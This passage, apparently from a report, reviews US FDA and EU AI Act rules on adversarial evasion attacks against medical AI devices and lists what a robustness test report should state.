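The binding US rule is section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which has applied since March 2023. It covers devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to cyber threats, but it doesn't mention evasion attacks. Manufacturers must give the FDA a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, maintain processes that give reasonable assurance of security, and list the device's software components.

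FDA guidance explains what the agency expects but doesn't bind manufacturers. Its guidance on device cybersecurity recommends an analysis of possible threats, security tests such as attempted break-ins, and controls to verify that data are authentic and unaltered. These controls help establish the data's provenance, but the guidance covers software in general and doesn't single out evasion. The January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices names evasion and recommends that manufacturers address it in their risk assessment and security testing. The draft doesn't specify a perturbation budget, which attacks to test or what attack success rate is acceptable.

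The FDA's guidance on clinical decision support addresses whether a program is a medical device. Software that analyses medical images or signals such as heart tracings normally is. A program that uses other patient information to make recommendations to a doctor may not be a device if the doctor can independently review the basis for them. If it isn't a device, Section 524B doesn't apply to it. Section 524B probably doesn't cover an insurer's claims-checking software either, because its purpose is to decide on payment, not to treat patients. The most credible fraud cases may therefore fall outside the device rules.

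### European Union rules

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act is the clearest legal requirement. As adopted in 2024, it requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their outputs or performance. Manufacturers must include, "where appropriate", measures against inputs designed to make the model err, such as adversarial examples and model evasion. Medical AI is high-risk if it is a device, or a safety component of one, that needs an independent assessment before sale. It is unclear how far the article covers fraud by authorised users, such as a clinic that submits its own altered photographs, because "unauthorised third parties" better describes intruders.

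Article 15 doesn't yet apply to medical devices. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, postponed the date for them to 2 August 2028. A model already on the market by then is exempt unless its design changes significantly, and the manufacturer can keep selling new units. Systems intended for use by public authorities, which may include those in some public hospitals, must still comply by 2 August 2030.

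The requirement could also become narrower. By 2 August 2027, the European Commission must specify where existing product law gives equal or better protection, so that parts of Articles 9 to 15 need not apply. EU medical device law requires information security and protection against unauthorised access, but it doesn't mention evasion attacks. If the Commission treated those general duties as equivalent, manufacturers might no longer have an explicit duty to address adversarial examples.

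There is also no agreed way to show compliance. The AI Act presumes that a system complies if it follows official "harmonised" standards. According to European Parliament Research's timeline *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026), only one of these had appeared, covering quality management, and the others were still in development.

| Rule | Names evasion | Binding | Evidence it asks for |
|---|---|---|---|
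| US section 524B | No | Yes | Vulnerability plan, secure processes, list of software components |
| FDA cybersecurity guidance | No | No | Threat analysis, security tests, data integrity controls |
| FDA draft on AI-enabled devices | Yes | No | AI threats in the risk assessment and security tests |
| FDA decision support guidance | No | No | None on attacks |
| EU medical device law | No | Yes | Evidence of information security |
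| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Yes | From 2 August 2028 for medical devices | Suitable measures, with no standard test yet |

### What a robustness report should state

Reporting standards for medical research don't fill this gap. TRIPOD+AI, for studies of prediction models, and CONSORT-AI, for clinical trials of AI, cover the data and the model's performance but don't require a test under attack. CLAIM, a checklist for AI in medical imaging, includes an analysis of robustness or sensitivity but doesn't specify which changes to test. A study can follow all three and still omit the denominator of the attack's success rate or what the attacker knew about the defence.

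A useful report would state:

- who the attacker is, which data they can change, and what they know about the model and its defences
- the perturbation budget in clinical units, such as millivolts or millimoles per litre
- the biological rules applied, and how many genuine records break them
- accuracy before and after the attack, with the denominator and the number of failed attacks
- the effect of random or realistic measurement errors of the same size
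- whether clinicians who hadn't seen the originals gave the altered results the same diagnosis
- the defence's false-alarm rate on normal data and its cost in ordinary accuracy for each disease
- the result of an adaptive attack on the complete system
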